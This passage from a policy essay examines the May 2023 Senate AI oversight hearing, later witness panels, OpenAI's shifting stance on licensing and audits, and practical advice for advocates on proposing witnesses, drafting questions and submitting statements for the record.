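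OpenAI moved back towards binding rules that September, two months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. He wanted Congress to require common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, but only of a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", not of start-ups or small developers. A few days later he endorsed the independent audits in a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time OpenAI had backed such a federal requirement, although Altman had asked senators for independent audits in 2023.

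The company moved less than it might seem. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI's requests included a mandatory check, before deployment, that a model behaves as its developers intend. Lehane's post describes this as a step OpenAI had taken with its own Astra model. He also said that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but he did not ask for a licence that a regulator could refuse or withdraw.

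OpenAI had meanwhile been backing state laws that Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* described as ones "the industry can live with", which sounds like the empty rules West described. Yet Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois approach, which includes mandatory outside audits. Audits can also become a checkbox exercise, but they require more of a company than a promise to test its own models.

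These events weaken the charge that Altman wanted licensing in order to keep out competitors. A company with that aim would have had little reason to campaign against government approval, and OpenAI proposed to spare small developers in both 2023 and 2026. But Altman may have had that aim in 2023 and dropped the idea once Washington lost interest in licensing.

The charge that the industry would end up with weak rules has held up better. From May 2025 OpenAI opposed giving the government power to block a model. By late 2026 it had accepted compulsory audits but still had not called for the government to have that power. Congress has passed no licensing law. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found Congress divided in September 2026, with OpenAI the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate. The lack of a law would count as capture only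 if companies had caused it, and Congress can fail to act for other reasons. Coons said at the hearing that Congress had not passed a data privacy law even though the industry had been asking for one.

West's complaint about postponing accountability also looks stronger in hindsight. Altman proposed licensing only for future systems, but as OpenAI built much more powerful models, he argued against requiring companies to get approval to release them.

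## Who was invited to testify, and how advocates can be heard

West, Whittaker and Bender made their criticisms through reporters because none of them testified at the hearing. Two of the three witnesses represented companies, and Oremus thought the subcommittee had overlooked the people who raised concerns first. He told WNYC that members of Google's ethical AI team had written a paper a few years earlier about the energy that ever-larger language models use and the biases in their training data, and that Google would not let them publish it. They were still active critics in 2023, but he said the subcommittee did not invite them. None of them is on the witness list.

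### What would a balanced panel look like?

Witness balance depends on how much senators let each witness say, as well as on who is invited. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Altman gives the first answer in ten of the thirteen senators' opening rounds, Montgomery in three, and Marcus in none. Blackburn and Ossoff questioned only Altman, and Padilla questioned only the two executives. Marcus got some more time by asking to speak, as when he told Klobuchar he wanted to add something about local news. Adding another critic to the panel would not have changed much if senators still mainly wanted to talk to Altman.

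The panel also lacked expertise on some of the senators' questions. Altman told Graham that liability law and military uses were outside his field, and told Ossoff that privacy experts could explain what a privacy law needs much better than he could. Marcus was unsure when Coons asked which international body should lead. An independent specialist in technology law would have given the senators better answers, regardless of that person's view of OpenAI. All three witnesses wanted new federal rules, so nobody argued against having them.

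Nobody testified about being harmed by AI, either, so Blackburn had to speak for the songwriters. Yet only three months earlier, the Judiciary Committee had heard Emma Lembke describe how social media had harmed her health as she grew up. Durbin quoted her in a written question to Altman after the May hearing.

Marcus is hard to classify as either an industry witness or an independent one. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, described Altman as testifying alongside "other representatives from the artificial intelligence industry", which counts Marcus as one of them. He had founded AI companies, one of which Uber bought. But when TechCrunch asked him that week whether everyone who understood these systems already worked for a company, he said that he did not work for one. He wanted public money for a kind of AI research he had long championed, and he was open to a role in a future AI agency,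 but neither interest gave him a reason to go easy on OpenAI or IBM. He was independent of both companies, but he could not describe from experience how Google had treated its own critics.

### The subcommittee's later panels

The subcommittee later held more hearings on AI. The table compares the May panel with three later ones and leaves out two narrower hearings in early 2024, on journalism and election deepfakes. A witness counts as speaking for a company only if the company sent them.

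| Hearing | Speaking for a company | Other witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM) | Gary Marcus |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
| September 2023 | Brad Smith (Microsoft), William Dally (Nvidia) | Woodrow Hartzog |
| September 2024 | None | Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders, David Evan Harris |

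Five of the nine witnesses at the 2023 hearings represented companies, and none of the four in September 2024 did. Of the 2023 witnesses, Bengio and Russell are computer scientists, and Hartzog is a law professor. The September 2024 witnesses had all worked in or helped govern a large AI company. Toner had sat on OpenAI's board, Saunders had worked there, Harris had worked at Meta, and Mitchell, one of the researchers missing from the May 2023 hearing, had worked at Google. By then Mitchell worked at Hugging Face, but she testified in a personal capacity.

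In Hendrix's transcript of the September 2024 hearing, Mitchell says that incentives inside technology companies push developers to launch products quickly, which leaves little room to think about harm. She and her colleagues responded by putting some of that thinking into a form companies could launch. They invented model cards, documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people.

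The same panel also let senators check what Altman had told them. Hawley read Toner the part of Altman's opening statement about extensive testing and independent audits before every release, and asked if it was accurate. She said OpenAI could accurately be described that way, but the question was how much was enough and who decided. She had already told Blumenthal that Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI, the kind of example nobody had given the senators in May 2023.

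But a panel with fewer executives may attract fewer senators. Thirteen came to hear Altman. The Senate Judiciary Committee's records list only five as present at the July hearing, where two of the three witnesses were academics, and seven at the September 2023 hearing. The difference is weak evidence, because many senators were flying back to Washington on the day of the July hearing and the subject was no longer new. Still, Marcus probably reached more people by testifying beside Altman than he would have on a panel of critics.

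The Senate did not move steadily towards inviting independent witnesses. When Altman testified again in May 2025, before a different committee, all four witnesses were executives.

### Schumer's closed forum

On 13 September 2023, the day after Smith and Dally testified, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held a private forum on AI. VentureBeat counted 22 participants, and Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023) reported that more than 60 senators attended. The guests included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Tech Policy Press noted that Smith and Nvidia's chief executive would also be there, so Microsoft and Nvidia met with senators in public one day and in private the next.

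Schumer argued that hearings built around senators' questions would not work for a subject this complex. He wanted experts to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", as VentureBeat quoted him. Axios (2023) reported that only Schumer and three colleagues would ask questions in the morning session. Other senators could submit theirs in writing, according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*.

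Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts objected that companies could lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Hawley refused to attend the event and called it "a giant cocktail party".

The guest list was broader than the May panel in that it included Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, and Deb Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms. German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* welcomed their inclusion but warned that prepared remarks from chief executives would be of limited use without more dialogue. Secrecy was the bigger problem for advocates, because nobody could quote a private conversation the way Hawley read Altman's public 2023 testimony back to Toner.

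### How committees choose witnesses

Nobody can testify without an invitation. Committee staff look for possible witnesses and often interview them, and the chair then usually sends a formal letter, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Committees generally try to include a range of views, but they can choose to hear only one side. They sometimes invite a celebrity to attract press coverage.

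Minority-party members of a committee can call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if a majority of them ask the chair before it ends. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2015) describes this rule as a safeguard that senators rarely invoke, because the two parties usually negotiate a witness list. The parties seem to have done so in May 2023, when Republicans were in the minority. Coons thanked Blumenthal and Hawley for working closely together to assemble the panel.

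The rule helps outside critics only if the minority party wants to hear from them. When both parties want to hear from the same chief executive, critics have to persuade the subcommittee's staff. According to the subcommittee's records, the people to approach in 2023 were David Stoopler, chief counsel for the Democrats, and John Ehrett, chief counsel for the Republicans.

### Proposing a witness and briefing staff

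An advocate should suggest a witness to both parties' staff and explain what that person knows that the likely witnesses don't. A law professor would have been a good suggestion for the May 2023 hearing. If the staff decline, the witness may be better suited to another hearing. Blumenthal announced at the start that more hearings would follow, and Mitchell testified when the subcommittee held one about what company insiders had seen.

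Insiders need more help than academics do. Toner could answer only within her confidentiality obligations. Saunders told the senators that if they wanted to hear about problems inside AI companies, employees needed a clear point of contact and legal protection. An advocate who proposes an insider as a witness should make sure that person has legal advice before they talk to staff.

Advocates can also influence a hearing without a witness on the panel. Hawley based his first question about elections on a month-old paper showing that language models could predict public opinion. Klobuchar and her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the tweet directed voters to a made-up address. Advocates can brief senators on similar material, such as a recent finding with an obvious consequence or a failure that staff can reproduce, preferably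 one involving the senator's own state.

Advocates should stay in contact with congressional offices after the hearing. Marcus was still in Washington later that week, meeting lawmakers and their staff to try to turn his proposals into policy. Harris, who had helped write two California bills on deepfakes and elections, told senators in 2024 that laws need "shalls" rather than "mays", because many companies will delay or avoid anything voluntary. That advice is useful to anyone offering draft wording to Congress, but the California bills were still awaiting the governor's signature, so he could not yet say whether they worked.

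### Drafting questions with follow-ups

Staff have little use for a list of twenty questions when a senator has seven minutes. Two or three are enough if each comes with a follow-up for the answer the witness is likely to give. Blackburn's request for a promise on artists' consent was a good question, but Altman answered by talking about Jukebox. Her office could have prepared something like this:

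- **Question:** Did OpenAI train GPT-4 on copyrighted works without the owners' permission?
- **If he talks about another product or about meetings with artists:** I asked about GPT-4. Is the answer yes, no, or that you don't know?
- **If he doesn't know:** Will you send this committee a written answer within two weeks?

Every version leaves Altman with an admission, a commitment or a refusal on the record.

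### Sending a statement for the record

Anyone can send a committee a statement, although the chair decides what to print. Blumenthal put ten outside submissions into the May 2023 record.

| Submission | Date in 2023 | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Association for Computing Machinery, letter | 12 May | 12 |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy, letter | 11 May | 2 |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy, letter to The Economist | 11 May | 1 |
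| Center for AI and Digital Policy, report | April | 1,266 |
| Chamber of Progress, letter | 16 May | 3 |
| Future of Life Institute, memorandum | 15 May | 3 |
| IEEE-USA, letter | 22 May | 2 |
| Public Knowledge, letter | 16 May | 2 |
| Stability AI, letter | 13 May | 15 |
| Ed Stackhouse, Alphabet Workers Union member, letter | 15 May | At least 1 |

The hearing record is more varied than the panel was. It includes professional societies, a consumer group, a technology industry group and a worker, although the worker's letter comes last, on page 1,481. Only IEEE-USA, which represents engineers, submitted material during the week Blumenthal allowed after the hearing.

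The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses countries' AI policies, supplied a report that takes up about 85% of the volume. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, sent three pages the day before the hearing. A busy staff member could read them that evening and take a question from them. A long report is useful as a reference, but advocates who send one should put their request to senators in a short covering letter.

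Neither document had a visible effect on the day, because no senator mentioned any of the ten submissions. The Future of Life Institute kept trying other ways to be heard. *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI* (Aguirre, 2023), published on the day of the July hearing, set out five principles for regulation. By October the institute's president, Max Tegmark, had a place at one of Schumer's later forums, and *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (Tegmark, 2023) thanked the senators for the chance to speak. The institute might have been invited without the memorandum, since it was already well known for its open letter calling for a pause.

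### Suggesting written questions

After a hearing, advocates can still suggest written questions for senators to send to witnesses. Durbin, Kennedy and Tillis each sent Altman three, and Blumenthal sent one. Blackburn's office would have been an obvious one to approach, because she sent none despite having told Altman she had "a host of questions" about data security and privacy if there was a second round.

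Tillis's questions show what this can achieve. He asked what records OpenAI kept of the copyrighted works in its training data. Altman's reply gave more detail than any senator had got from him in person. He said that the company kept records of its training data, and that most of the publicly accessible material came from sources such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

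Tillis also asked about works that OpenAI had already used without giving their creators any control. Altman wrote that the company did not believe "that anyone's ability to learn from a work should be restricted" and pointed out that website owners could block Common Crawl. This signaled opposition to a consent rule much more clearly than anything he had told Blackburn. He still did not say what would happen to works already in the training data.

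Broad questions drew much less information. Kennedy asked about the most important factors in writing a law, and Durbin asked which regulations Altman supported. Altman sent them identical five-paragraph answers. Marcus also gave both senators the same list of measures. Senators can't interrupt a written answer, so a written question has to ask for a particular fact and include a separate part for anything the witness might leave out.

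### What a witness can learn from Marcus

Marcus did well when Kennedy asked for specific rules. He numbered his measures and began with a safety review, which was easy to picture, while Montgomery had lost time defining her terms. A witness can prepare two or three similarly concrete measures and say what each would require someone to do.

Marcus was less ready to explain how his proposals would work. When Durbin asked how an international body could get authority over companies everywhere, Marcus said it was probably over his pay grade. He later gave a written answer that would have been useful at the hearing. In it, he suggested using the FDA's organisation chart as a starting point for a national agency, with separate directors for different kinds of AI or different risks.

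Marcus's best intervention was pointing out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then gave a vague reply, which Blumenthal was still quoting at the hearing in September 2024. Witnesses can't cross-examine each other, but they can point out an unanswered question and leave the chair to ask it. Marcus had less basis for vouching for Altman's sincerity, which he later regretted.

### Does any of this change policy?

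The best evidence that testimony influenced legislation comes from Blumenthal. In July 2023 he said that panelists at the two earlier hearings had told senators that Section 230 should not protect AI, and that he and Hawley had introduced a bill "based on that feedback". By September the two senators also had a framework that included licensing, an independent oversight body and access to data for researchers. Marcus had asked for versions of all three, but so had other people, and Altman had asked for licensing.

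Testimony may have mattered less than Blumenthal suggested. He had wanted to abolish Section 230 for about fifteen years, and Hawley said in May that it would be easy to exclude generative AI from it. The witnesses probably gave them support for a bill they already wanted. Advocates can still use this, since they will usually get further by finding a sympathetic senator and supplying evidence than by trying to convert a hostile one. But the bill did not become law in that Congress, even though its two sponsors were from opposite parties and none of the witnesses objected.
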